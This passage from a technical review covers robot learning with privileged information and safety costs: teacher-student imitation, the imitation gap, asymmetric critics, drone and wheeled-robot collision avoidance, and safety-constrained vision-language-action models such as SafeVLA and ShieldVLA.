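A robot that relies on people to make way becomes dangerous when they don't, and Liu and colleagues note that methods that assume mutual avoidance can fail in this case. The state includes whether a person has noticed the robot, but the robot's sensors may give little sign of it. An attentive person and one looking at a phone can have the same position and speed, yet the robot can edge forward in front of the first and should stop for the second. Position labels like those used in Habitat and HEIGHT don't distinguish the two people until one of them reacts.

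The robot can prompt such a reaction. *Target Reaching Behaviour* describes an earlier system that clears its path by moving, speaking, drawing in its arm or touching the person. The paper reports that this system resolved freezing while keeping the robot's path safe. A person who steps aside after the robot speaks also shows that they know it is there.

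## Robots trained by a teacher that sees more than they do

Scofano and colleagues trained one component of their robot, the adapter, to reproduce numbers that another network had computed from a person's true locations. Engineers often train a whole policy in a similar way. First they use rewards and collision penalties to train a *teacher* policy in a simulator, where it receives the exact positions of all obstacles. Then they train a *student* policy to choose the same actions using only the sensors the robot will carry, such as cameras. Driving researchers call this Learning by Cheating, and their teachers are often hand-written programs instead of trained networks, as Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues explain in *LEAD* (2025).

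The method saves a lot of computing because a teacher that receives a short list of distances can practise for millions of steps without rendered images. The student then receives a correct action for every image, which is a much more direct signal than an occasional penalty. But in the method's basic form, the student never receives penalties for collisions, which affect it only by changing what the teacher does.

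### How a student averages its teacher's actions

In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, the student trains on recordings of the teacher. In *DAgger*, a common refinement, the student also acts during training, and the teacher supplies the actions it would have taken in the situations the student reaches. This helps the student recover from its own mistakes but doesn't add anything to its inputs.

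Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar. Behind the pillar, hidden from the camera, a box blocks either the left or the right passage, each in half of the trials. The teacher receives the position of the box and steers 30 degrees towards the free side. The student receives the same image in both cases. If training minimises the squared difference between the two steering angles, the student's average error for an angle a is

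½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

which is smallest at a = 0. The student therefore drives straight into the pillar, which is in plain view and which the teacher always avoids.

A student that outputs probabilities for separate actions has a different problem. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best imitation under the usual training loss is

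π_student(a | o) = E[ π_teacher(a | s) | o ]

The student adopts the teacher's action probabilities, averaged over all the states that produce the observation o. At the pillar, it goes left or right with equal probability, so it takes the blocked passage in half of the trials. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*.

In the doorway example, the robot's teacher knows whether somebody is behind the frame. For any penalty weight λ above 1, the teacher waits in the 10% of trials when somebody is there and goes in the other 90%. A student without a detector learns from this teacher to go at random with probability 0.9, so it hits a person in 9% of trials. Raising λ to 1,000 doesn't change either robot's behavior, because the teacher already never hits anyone. Training the student directly with that penalty would have taught it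 to stay put.

With the detector from the first section, the student does better, but it still goes through the door after one alarm in three, because a third of alarms are false and the teacher goes through in those trials. The student hits a person in about 4% of trials, compared with 1% for a policy trained directly on the penalty with a suitable λ. Always taking the most probable action would solve the problem here, but if only 40% of alarms were genuine, a robot following that rule would go through the door after every alarm, however harmful a collision would be.

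Imitation also fails to teach actions that only the student needs, such as looking around. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks there. An agent that doesn't know should pick a direction, walk until it can see the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. The student instead steps left or right at random until it comes near an end. If each end is ten steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, the sensible search takes 19 steps on average and the student's takes 91.

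Weihs and colleagues propose that the student imitate the teacher selectively. A second network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observation. The student copies the teacher where the prediction is accurate and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. Other designs give the student more information. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), the student receives its past observations and a plan computed from the initial scene.

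### Privileged information for the value estimator only

Designers can also give the true state only to the critic, the value estimator from the first section, and leave the policy's inputs unchanged, as in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). The policy then learns from the results of its own actions instead of copying a teacher. If it drives into the pillar, the estimated value of that action falls, and the policy can learn to stop or to look behind the pillar first. At the doorway, its behavior again depends on the penalty weight.

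Even with Baisero's correction, which gives the privileged critic the history as well as the state, the basic algorithm can need an impractically large number of trials in some problems, according to a proof in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024). *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state in place of the whole state, so a designer could add only the distance to the nearest obstacle. Privileged inputs also help learned models of the world, but there is still no detailed explanation of why, according to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026).

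In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues used simulated walking robots to show that whether it is better to copy a teacher or to train without privileged information depends on how random the environment is. They also found that the teacher that performs best in the target environment is not always the best one to copy, and that adding noise to the teacher's movements during its training sometimes produced a better student.

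### Taking information away from the teacher by hand

When a teacher uses information that the student lacks, the most direct remedy is to remove that information from the teacher. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a rule-based driving teacher in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The original teacher braked for pedestrians that the student's cameras could not capture. The revised one ignores road users outside the camera view. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for nearby hazards even when their exact speed implies they will pass safely, because the student can't measure speed that precisely.

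The researchers then trained the same student network on equally large sets of recordings from both teachers. On routes of about two kilometres, the student's driving score, which combines progress with deductions for collisions and other violations, rose from 22.5 out of 100 with the original teacher to 34.1 with the modified one. On short routes it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The teacher's own score stayed the same. The researchers changed both what the teacher knew and how cautiously it drove, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

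To edit a teacher like this, the designer must know in advance which facts the student can recover. Two recent methods try to learn which facts these are during training.

### Student-Informed Teacher Training

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student together and penalise the teacher for behaviour that the student can't copy. The teacher maximises

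E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − λ₁ · D(π_teacher ‖ π_student) ) ]

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if both networks give the same action probabilities and grows as they differ. For the continuous actions in their robot tasks, D amounts to the squared difference between the two networks' average actions, divided by the variance of those actions. The weight λ₁ plays the same part as the price of a collision in the first section, except that the teacher now pays for being hard to imitate.

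As part of the reward, the penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student would act differently. The researchers also use D directly as a training loss, which pulls the teacher's actions towards the student's in the situations it does enter. They train a third network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's inputs, so they need to render images for only some of the steps. They use those images to train the student and to keep the third network up to date.

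They motivate the method with a known bound on how much reward a student loses by imitating imperfectly:

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2√2 · r_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step and ε is the upper limit on the average divergence. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00005, so it motivates the method but offers little assurance about a particular robot.

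In their first test, an agent has to reach a goal beyond a maze, where a safe path runs through deadly lava. The teacher can tell the path from the lava, but the student's inputs mark both as occupied. An ordinary teacher goes through the maze, and its student fails. With the new penalty, the teacher goes around the maze, and the student follows it to the goal in every test run. The student still can't recognise lava, but it has learned a detour, like the blind robot in the first section.

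In the second test, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must follow a velocity command that could take it into one of four pillars. The teacher receives the positions of the pillars, and its reward includes a penalty for crashing that grows with speed. The student has a forward-facing colour camera. A quadrotor can fly sideways or backwards, so a teacher that receives the pillars' positions doesn't need to point the camera at the pillars to avoid them.

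| Training method | Success rate of the student | Angle between camera and direction of flight | Pillars in view during a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 75.5° | 1.92 |
| DAgger | 8% | 78.6° | 2.42 |
| Best earlier method that adapts or supplements imitation | 35% | 46.7° | 2.33 |
| New method without the imitation penalty | 38% | 63.2° | 2.61 |
| New method | 46% | 32.2° | 3.51 |

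Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights, so the low success rates come from the students. With the imitation penalty, the teacher learned to turn the camera towards the direction of flight, although its task reward includes no term for the camera. Turning brings the pillar into the image, so the student can predict the evasive manoeuvre and diverges less from the teacher.

The penalty changed the camera angle much more than it changed the success rate, which rose from 38% to 46%, so more than half of the flights still failed. That increase is based on three training runs, and the results without the penalty varied by 11 percentage points.

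The improvement was larger in a third task, in which a robot arm had to open a drawer. The student received images from a camera near the arm, and the arm often blocked the camera's view of the handle. The new method succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 61% without the imitation penalty and 34% for DAgger. Some teachers learned to reach for the handle from above, and others lowered part of the arm to keep the handle visible. Success depended on λ₁, ranging from 77% to 95% across four settings, and varied widely between runs at some of them.

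### RAIL: training the teacher on shared information

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, restrict the teacher's inputs rather than change its reward. One encoder compresses the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. A single policy chooses actions from the teacher's list during training and from the student's list on the finished robot.

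For this to work, the two lists must agree whenever they describe the same moment. Let zᵢᵀ and zᵢˢ be the teacher's and the student's lists for moment i. The main loss rewards the encoders for matching each teacher list to the right student list in a batch of several hundred:

−log [ exp(zᵢᵀ · zᵢˢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢᵀ · zⱼˢ / τ) ]

The researchers average this with the same expression in the other direction. The constant τ, which the system also learns, sets how strictly the loss treats near matches. Only facts available to both the teacher and the student help with the matching. The student's list never varies with a fact that only the teacher has, so the encoder tends to drop that fact. A second loss pulls each matching pair closer together, and a third prevents changes in the encoders from suddenly altering the policy's actions. The full encoder objective is the sum of all three losses.

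The policy's own training must not change the encoders. When the researchers allowed it to, the encoders began to pass on the teacher's private information because doing so earned more reward. In the obstacle task described below, the teacher trained this way succeeded in 99% of trials, but its student succeeded in 18%.

That task, called TunnelVision, uses a small grid where obstacles may occupy about half of the cells. The agent can step in four directions or turn on the spot. Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point and ends the trial, and reaching the goal earns 1 point. The teacher sees all eight neighbouring cells, so it never needs to turn, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) had used a similar task for the same purpose.

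In the other three tasks, the agent lacks other kinds of information. In Corners, it must find out which corner of a grid is the target. In CollectHealth, it searches a room for boxes using a camera it can turn. In QuarterCheetah, it controls a running figure but sees only the right half of each image. COSIL, one of the baselines, trains the student with reinforcement learning and an added term that encourages agreement with a fixed teacher.

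| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's inputs | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

To succeed in TunnelVision, the RAIL student has to turn and check cells before it steps into them. It learned this from a teacher whose raw observation contained those cells. But the encoder removed them from the policy's input, so during training the policy had to turn to find the obstacles, and the collision penalty gave it a reason to turn.

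Mammadov and colleagues also checked whether missing information caused the four baselines to fail. When they gave the student the teacher's observations, or whole images in QuarterCheetah, all four matched or came close to their teachers. In Corners, they trained a separate classifier to predict the target corner from the teacher's compressed list at the start of a trial. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing randomly among four corners.

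As the bottom row of the table shows, plain reinforcement learning, with the penalty applied directly to the student, solved TunnelVision as well as RAIL and far better than any method that copied a fully informed teacher. RAIL did better than plain reinforcement learning only in the two tasks with images, where learning from reward alone is harder. All four tasks are simulations, and the researchers give no guarantee that the encoders remove everything the student can't recover. RAIL might also remove too much. If the student's encoder fails to pick out a thin cable that is visible in the image, the matching loss does little to preserve the cable in the teacher's encoding, and the teacher will then train as if the cable were invisible.

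### Finding obstacles by touch

A robot without a camera can learn about an obstacle by bumping into it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quadruped robot traversing 3D complex environments with limited perception*, trained a four-legged robot to get over, under or past obstacles using only its internal sensors. Its teacher receives a map of the space immediately around the body. The student must reconstruct the relevant features from its recent movements and a network's estimate of which part of the body has just hit something.

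In simulation, the student passed 89% to 96% of obstacles, depending on their type, compared with 99% to 100% for the teacher. Without the collision estimates, it passed 76% to 89%. The student needs collisions to detect obstacles, but the researchers still penalised them during training because the penalty sped up learning and discouraged unnecessary contact. The robot can therefore learn to limit further contact after the first collision. That is adequate for rocks, but a robot near people would need to detect them before touching them.

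### Quadrotor racing with and without a view of the obstacles

In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, a quadrotor got past pillars in less than half of its flights. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a drone without a teacher to race through gates among randomly placed obstacles, and reported far higher success rates. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but Sun and colleagues also trained a version without vision, which isolates the effect of the camera.

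The policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel depth image and 17 numbers, which include the drone's own motion and the positions of the next two gates. A recurrent layer lets it use earlier images. Each figure in the table is the share of ten simulated laps that the drone finished without a collision.

| Policy | S-shaped track | 3D circle | J-shaped track |
|---|---|---|---|
| With depth images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
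| Without depth images | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Earlier vision policy | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| With depth images, no penalty for closeness | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| With depth images, no recurrent layer | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| With depth images, no curriculum | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy without depth images trained with the same penalties and curriculum, but none of its inputs indicated where the obstacles were, so it faced the aliasing problem. It flew nearly as fast as the full version but finished only about a quarter of its laps, presumably those in which its usual route was clear.

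The earlier vision policy did receive images, so its low success rate needs another explanation. It learned to avoid obstacles only from discrete penalties, which the drone incurs after something has already gone wrong. Sun and colleagues subtract 4 points for a crash, and they also subtract a small amount at every step:

0.01 / (d + b)

where d is the distance to the nearest point of collision and b is a small constant. Ignoring b, the drone loses 0.01 points per step at a distance of one metre and 0.1 at ten centimetres. It can therefore learn that one approach is more dangerous than another even if neither ends in a crash.

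The designers had to keep this penalty small because the frame of a gate is also an obstacle, and a drone that avoided every obstacle would fly round the gates. To counteract this, the drone earns 5 points for every gate it passes, along with rewards for approaching and facing the next one. The reward for facing the gate also keeps the camera pointed roughly where the drone is going, a behaviour that the quadrotor in the teacher-student experiment had to discover.

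Sun and colleagues also train the drone in stages. It first learns each track at low speed without obstacles, then at low speed with random obstacles, and finally at full speed with more of them. The earlier method had no such stages and varied the tracks and obstacles together from the start. They train on ten different obstacle layouts in parallel, whereas earlier methods moved all the simulated drones to the same new layout after each round.

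Because of these differences, we can't tell why the new vision policy beat the earlier one. Removing the penalty for closeness lowers the average success rate to 37%, the same as the earlier policy's. This doesn't show that the penalty accounts for the whole gap, because removing the curriculum lowers the rate to zero, and the earlier policy had no curriculum either. The effects evidently depend on one another. Sun and colleagues didn't test their policy without the parallel layouts or isolate the effect of varying the tracks. The new policy learned each test track over 100 million steps, and they say it doesn't generalise to unfamiliar tracks, so part of its lead may come from solving a narrower problem. They used a single random seed, and ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

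The policy was also less reliable with more obstacles, finishing 70% to 80% of its laps when there were five between gates instead of two. A real drone completed all of its laps at up to 8 metres per second, with three trials on each track. It detected obstacles with its own depth camera, but an external motion-capture system supplied its position and speed.

### Training on images of a real room

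Simulated depth images look fairly similar to real ones. Simulated colour images usually look much less realistic, and a policy trained on them may learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulator. Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron (2025) therefore trained a two-wheeled robot on realistic colour images of an actual room (*Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis*).

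The researchers filmed the room for about five minutes and selected about 500 sharp frames. They used *Gaussian splatting* to turn these into a model that can render the room from any position in real time. A separate 3D mesh of the room supplied the distances used to compute penalties. A user steers the robot with a joystick, and the policy adds corrections. The policy earns up to 1 point per step, minus the size of its correction, and loses 100 points if the robot comes within two centimetres of an obstacle.

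The researchers first trained an encoder to estimate depth from 60,000 rendered images, using the correct distance for every pixel. The encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and the policy then learned to act on those numbers. The network therefore did not have to learn from the penalty how to find obstacles in the images.

With the joystick held forward, the policy cleared a wall corner and a rack in all of its simulated trials and in 60% of trials with the real robot. In another test in the same room, the robot had to avoid a red sofa that had been moved since the filming. It made ten attempts from each of five starting points and succeeded in 9, 6, 6, 4 and 0 of them.

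In most of the failures, the robot turned just far enough for the obstacle to leave the camera's view, then drove on and clipped it. The policy has no memory, so once the obstacle was out of the image, the robot's inputs were the same as if the way were clear. A record of the last few frames might solve this, but more realistic images wouldn't. From the fifth starting position, the robot instead failed by driving straight ahead, although the sofa was in view at the beginning.

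The robot also worked to some extent in places it had not trained in. It followed corridors in the same building, and outdoors it stopped for walls and parked cars. This suggests that an encoder trained on realistic images of one room can learn features useful elsewhere. The researchers didn't train a comparison policy on ordinary simulated images, so it is unknown how much the realism contributed.

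Outdoors, the robot drove towards bicycles and barred gates without correcting its course. The camera could capture them, so the robot probably either failed to recognise them or failed to act on what it recognised. To find out which, one can use the depth network to turn the 32 numbers back into a depth image. If a bicycle is missing from that image, the encoder probably failed to extract it, and a larger collision penalty for the policy would not fix that.

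## Vision-language-action models trained with safety costs

The wheeled robot that drove towards bicycles had an encoder trained on images of a single room. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, usually has at least one component pretrained on a huge collection of pictures. Researchers have now added safety costs to the training of such models. Their experiments help show whether pretraining can teach a policy to recognise hazards, which occasional penalties do poorly. The experiments differ in who or what labels the hazards.

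### What pretraining might contribute

*VLSA* (2025), which adds a separate constraint layer at run time, describes a vision-language-action model as a network that encodes the images and the instruction, combines them, and decodes the result into actions. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, joins two pretrained image encoders to a language model based on Llama 2. One of the encoders, SigLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions.

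Suppose a kitchen robot receives a penalty each time it touches a knife. Without pretraining, the network has to learn from a few dozen penalties what the images before them had in common. An encoder pretrained to match millions of images with captions probably produces similar features for most knives and different ones for spoons. The policy then only has to learn from the penalties how to act when the knife features appear, and what it learns from one knife should carry over to knives of other shapes.

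Pretraining may help less with judging distances than with naming objects, because captions rarely include how close a knife is to the edge of a table or how much room the robot's elbow has. Recognising a hazard also doesn't change behaviour by itself, as with the doorway robot's alarm.

### Five unsafe events in SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by copying shortest paths in simulation, and trained it further with safety costs. The robot has an arm on a mobile base, and it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. Its two colour cameras point at right angles, one in the direction of travel and the other at the arm. The network receives the instruction and both images, each 384 by 224 pixels. Its memory covers the last 100 steps. It chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres or turning 6 degrees.

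The researchers defined five unsafe events and wrote a rule for each, which the simulator applies during training.

| Unsafe event | When the simulator counts it |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides where few of the nearby points on the map are reachable |
| Blind spot | It hits an object that is out of view but was in view earlier |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable things |
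| Critical point | An object that was balanced precariously moves or falls |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an object on a list that includes gas and handsaws |

Most of these rules use privileged information. To find precariously balanced objects, for instance, the program slightly pushes every object in the home, runs the physics for a few frames, records which objects moved too far, and puts everything back. The policy has to predict from the images alone whether a cup is likely to fall.

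The blind-spot rule is different because it applies only if the object was in view earlier. The robot's image history therefore includes the hazard, as long as the network's memory reaches back far enough. A robot that still hits the object has failed to remember it, recognise it or act on it.

The published rules seem not to cover some collisions. A robot would apparently receive no penalty for driving into a heavy chair in plain view in the middle of an open room, because the robot isn't in a corner and the chair isn't in a blind spot, fragile, precariously balanced or on the list of dangerous equipment.

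### The training step

For every action, the algorithm estimates how much more task reward and how much more cost it brought than expected. Call these two estimates Aʳ and Aᶜ. Training makes actions more probable in proportion to

(Aʳ − λAᶜ) / (1 + λ)

and limits how far a single update can change the policy. The weight λ has the same role as in the first section. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with it. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 9, cost makes up nine tenths of the total.

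After each round, the algorithm adds 0.035 × (average cost − limit) to λ. The limit is 20% of the cost the model reached when trained for task reward alone, or about 2.3 violations per episode for navigation. If the average cost is 12, λ rises by 0.34 in one round. In navigation, the cost usually dropped below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps.

Events that unfold over several steps are harder to learn from. If the robot bumps a table and a cup falls off later, the program assigns the cost to the last step of the sequence, so the policy has to learn from that later cost that the bump was the mistake. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of assigning this cost to future work.

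### Fewer violations, and which ones remained

The next table compares SafeVLA with the model it started from and with two other ways of continuing that model's training. Cost is the average number of violations per episode of up to 600 steps, in homes the robot had not trained in.

| Training | Navigation: success | Cost | Pick-up: success | Cost | Both in turn: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
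| Starting model | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Task reward minus costs | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduced the sum of the three costs by 83.58% compared with training on task reward alone. Its success rate rose by 3.85% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. SafeVLA therefore became much safer without completing fewer tasks, unlike the doorway robot, which had few collisions because it stayed at its home position. SafeVLA still committed eight violations per episode in the longest task.

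In a navigation test with nearly the same total cost, training with the constraint cut corner violations from 7.79 to 0.54 per episode, a reduction of 93%. Blind-spot collisions fell by only 71%, from 3.73 to 1.09, and made up more than 60% of the remaining cost. Hazards the robot had to remember were evidently harder to avoid than confined spaces.

Of the five categories, dangerous equipment depends most on knowing what an object is, so it should benefit most from pretraining. But contact with it was rare. The model trained for task reward alone touched such equipment 0.02 times per episode, and SafeVLA did so 0.065 times. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five categories, which is true relative to the starting model but not relative to the model trained for task reward alone. The rates are too low to show that the constraint made the robot worse, and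 they are also little evidence that it learned to recognise dangerous objects.

Two further experiments show that pretraining was not enough. In the first, the researchers trained the same model with the same constraint, but in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements. In the usual navigation test, its safety cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. If the pretrained features had been enough for the robot to generalise from a few penalties, the choice of training scenes should have mattered less.

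In the second, Zhang and colleagues gave a version of the starting model the correct box around the target object in every image. It succeeded more often, but its safety cost rose in all three tasks, from 14.6 to 23.5 in navigation. Recognising the target helped the robot reach it but didn't help it avoid other objects along the way. They don't report a direct test of pretraining, which would apply the same costs to a network of the same design with an untrained encoder.

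### New appearances of known hazards

To test how well the learned behaviour generalises, the researchers changed the simulator's graphics. They varied the brightness and colour of the light, repainted floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings, and gave the furniture and other objects new materials.

| Condition | Cost, navigation | Cost, pick-up | Cost, both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.98 |
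| New room colours | 3.10 | 1.82 | 15.34 |
| New lighting | 2.49 | 0.69 | 8.52 |
| New materials | 2.98 | 0.64 | 8.24 |
| All three | 3.21 | 0.41 | 12.50 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the unchanged cost of the longest task as 8.08 in one table and 8.98 in another.)

They conclude that the safe behaviour is robust, and costs did stay low in absolute terms, but navigation costs rose by 59% on average and exceeded the training limit of 2.3 in all four altered conditions. The policy apparently relied partly on colours that had accompanied the hazards in training. It can't have relied on them entirely, because it still did much better than the unconstrained model did with unchanged graphics.

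These tests changed the appearance of known hazards. They varied the color of a corner and the material of the cup on the edge of the table, but not the corner's shape or the cup's position. Tests in 81 other types of scene, including hospitals, put the robot in unfamiliar rooms but also did not isolate a kind of hazard for which it had never received a penalty. In those scenes, SafeVLA averaged 1.0 violations per episode, compared with 10.5 for the model trained for task reward alone.

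In one experiment, GPT-4 proposed five further types of unsafe behaviour at the researchers' request, including collisions with walls, getting stuck in doorways, and misuse of electrical appliances. SafeVLA reduced these violations from 9.6 per episode in the starting model to 0.5, although none of the five types was a separate category in its training. But the original rules already covered between 95% and 100% of these violations, so the robot had been penalised for almost all of this behaviour under other categories.

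A stricter test would leave one kind of hazard out of training. The robot could train with penalties for touching handsaws and glassware, for example, and then work near a lit candle. If it kept clear of the candle, pretrained knowledge would be a plausible explanation.

SafeVLA also committed fewer violations on tasks that were practically impossible, averaging 2.2 per episode, compared with 71.7 for the model trained for task reward alone. SafeVLA often explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving, so part of the difference comes from encountering fewer hazards, although stopping is a sensible response to an impossible task.

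The researchers then deployed the policy on a physical robot with two arms and a camera. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or collision rates. Because real images differ from simulated ones, they used other pretrained programs to convert the camera images into object positions and orientations. These programs did part of the recognition, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the policy's own encoder can find hazards in real images.

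### Safety scores from a vision-language model

SafeVLA's rules require a simulator that keeps a record of every object. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, obtain most of their labels from another network instead. It is a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL, in a version with 8 billion parameters, and it rates single camera frames during training. For a robot that drives among obstacles, it answers five questions about each frame with a number between 0 and 1:

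- how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5);
- whether the robot is touching it (weight 5);
- whether the robot is heading towards it (weight 4);
- how much room there is to get around it (weight 3);
- how much of it is hidden (weight 2).

The weighted sum ρ measures the danger in the frame. The simulator adds one fact per episode, namely whether anything unsafe happened. Tayal and Nambi apply this label to every frame of the episode and fit a curve that converts ρ into a probability of danger. From the curve they get a *safety margin* for each frame,

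ℓ = −(aρ + b)

where a and b are the two fitted numbers. The margin is positive for frames that look safe and negative for frames that look unsafe.

A safety critic then learns to predict the worst margin still to come if the robot takes a certain action. Its training target is

(1 − γ) ℓ + γ min(ℓ, Q′)

where Q′ is the critic's own estimate for the next step and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose a robot is on a path with margins of 3, 2, −1 and 4. Leaving out the discount, the critic's value is already −1 at the first step, two steps before the violation. A sum of the margins would be 8 and would hide the danger.

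When the critic's value is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward. When it is below the threshold, training leaves out the task reward and shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's value. Tayal and Nambi call this a gate. Their finished robot runs without the critic or the vision-language model. SafeVLA's method instead weighs reward against cost at every step.

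Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods in five simulated environments, with 200 test episodes in each. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the task without a violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA: success | Cost | ShieldVLA: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot among obstacles | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
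| SafeVLA's navigation task | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| SafeVLA's longest task | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

Success was 13 percentage points higher on average. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the results in this table give 47% if each environment counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together. SafeVLA reached the target in 86.5% of episodes in its own navigation task. This comparison uses a stricter definition of success, reaching the target without any violation, which SafeVLA met in 59% of episodes.

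An experiment with the wheeled robot separates the effect of the gate from that of the critic. When Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and the scores but used them as an ordinary penalty, the robot succeeded in 33% of episodes, with a safety cost of 7.80. SafeVLA's method succeeded in 34%, with a safety cost of 14.6. The new critic and its labels therefore seem to account for most of the drop in safety cost, while the gate seems to account for the increase in success.

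ShieldVLA also had lower safety costs than SafeVLA under new colours and lighting. In SafeVLA's navigation task, ShieldVLA's cost fell from 1.44 to 0.77 when both changed, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.82 to 3.27. Tayal and Nambi explain that the critic's estimates become more conservative when images look unfamiliar, so the gate steers the robot to safety earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gate operates only during training and the colours and lighting changed afterwards. The policy may have learned more general signs of danger, but the experiment doesn't test this. As in SafeVLA's tests, the hazards themselves stayed the same.

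### When the labelling model misses the hazard

A labelling model can cause the opposite of the problem in the first section, where the training program had information about a person whom the policy's inputs didn't show. If the labelling model rates a hazardous frame as safe, the policy receives no penalty, even if the robot's camera clearly shows the hazard and the network has a feature for it.

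If the vision-language model in ShieldVLA consistently overlooks a thin cable on the floor, the critic will tend to learn a positive value for driving over it. The gate then opens, and training considers only the task reward. The record of whether the episode was unsafe can't correct this, because it affects the scores only through a and b, which shift and stretch the scale. If a frame with a cable and a frame without one have the same ρ, they also get the same margin, so the aliasing is in the labels rather than the observations.

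Judging by Tayal and Nambi's own measurements, the model is likely to miss hazards. They report its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe frame as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The model achieved 0.548 in SafeVLA's navigation task. This figure understates its accuracy, because many harmless frames are labelled unsafe just for coming from unsafe episodes. But with the wheeled robot, where the true distances were available for comparison, the model still achieved only 0.512 on difficult frames shortly before contact.

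To improve the scores, Tayal and Nambi looked for pairs in which a safe frame scored worse than an unsafe one. They showed these pairs to a larger model, which suggested more questions, such as how far the obstacle overlaps the space the robot occupies. Adding two new questions raised the AUROC to 0.608. This procedure can find a missed hazard only if a person or another system has already labelled the frame unsafe.

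The scoring model receives a single image without the earlier ones, so it can't reliably answer some questions. One, for SafeVLA's tasks, is whether the robot hit an object it saw earlier but can no longer see. Blind spots were also the largest source of SafeVLA's remaining violations.

These weak labels may have produced a better policy partly because accurate labels mattered less than the design of the training. A smaller version of the vision-language model, with 2 billion parameters, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55 on the difficult frames. Yet the wheeled robot trained on its scores succeeded in 56% of episodes with a safety cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the robot trained on the larger version's scores.

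Another comparison replaced the scores with a signal from the simulator for whether the robot was colliding. This cut the wheeled robot's safety cost from 6.90 to 2.80 and the arm's from 3.50 to 1.20, but both robots succeeded less often. Tayal and Nambi argue that a signal without gradations makes the gate too restrictive. In SafeVLA's longest task, however, the collision signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60% and also increased the safety cost. The vision-language model therefore offers an alternative to detailed simulator labels, but not a consistently safer one.

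### Contact predicted in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after an action, so the arm can practise without breaking anything. The world model is adapted from a video generator called Wan 2.2. Given the current scene and eight proposed movements, it generates the next eight frames, then continues from its own output.

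One evaluator judges from the generated frames how well the task is going. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. It uses the movements and the world model's internal description of the scene before them, but not the frames that follow. In a test on one task, adding information about those frames raised the share of episodes completed without a collision only from 48% to 50%, and overall success fell slightly.

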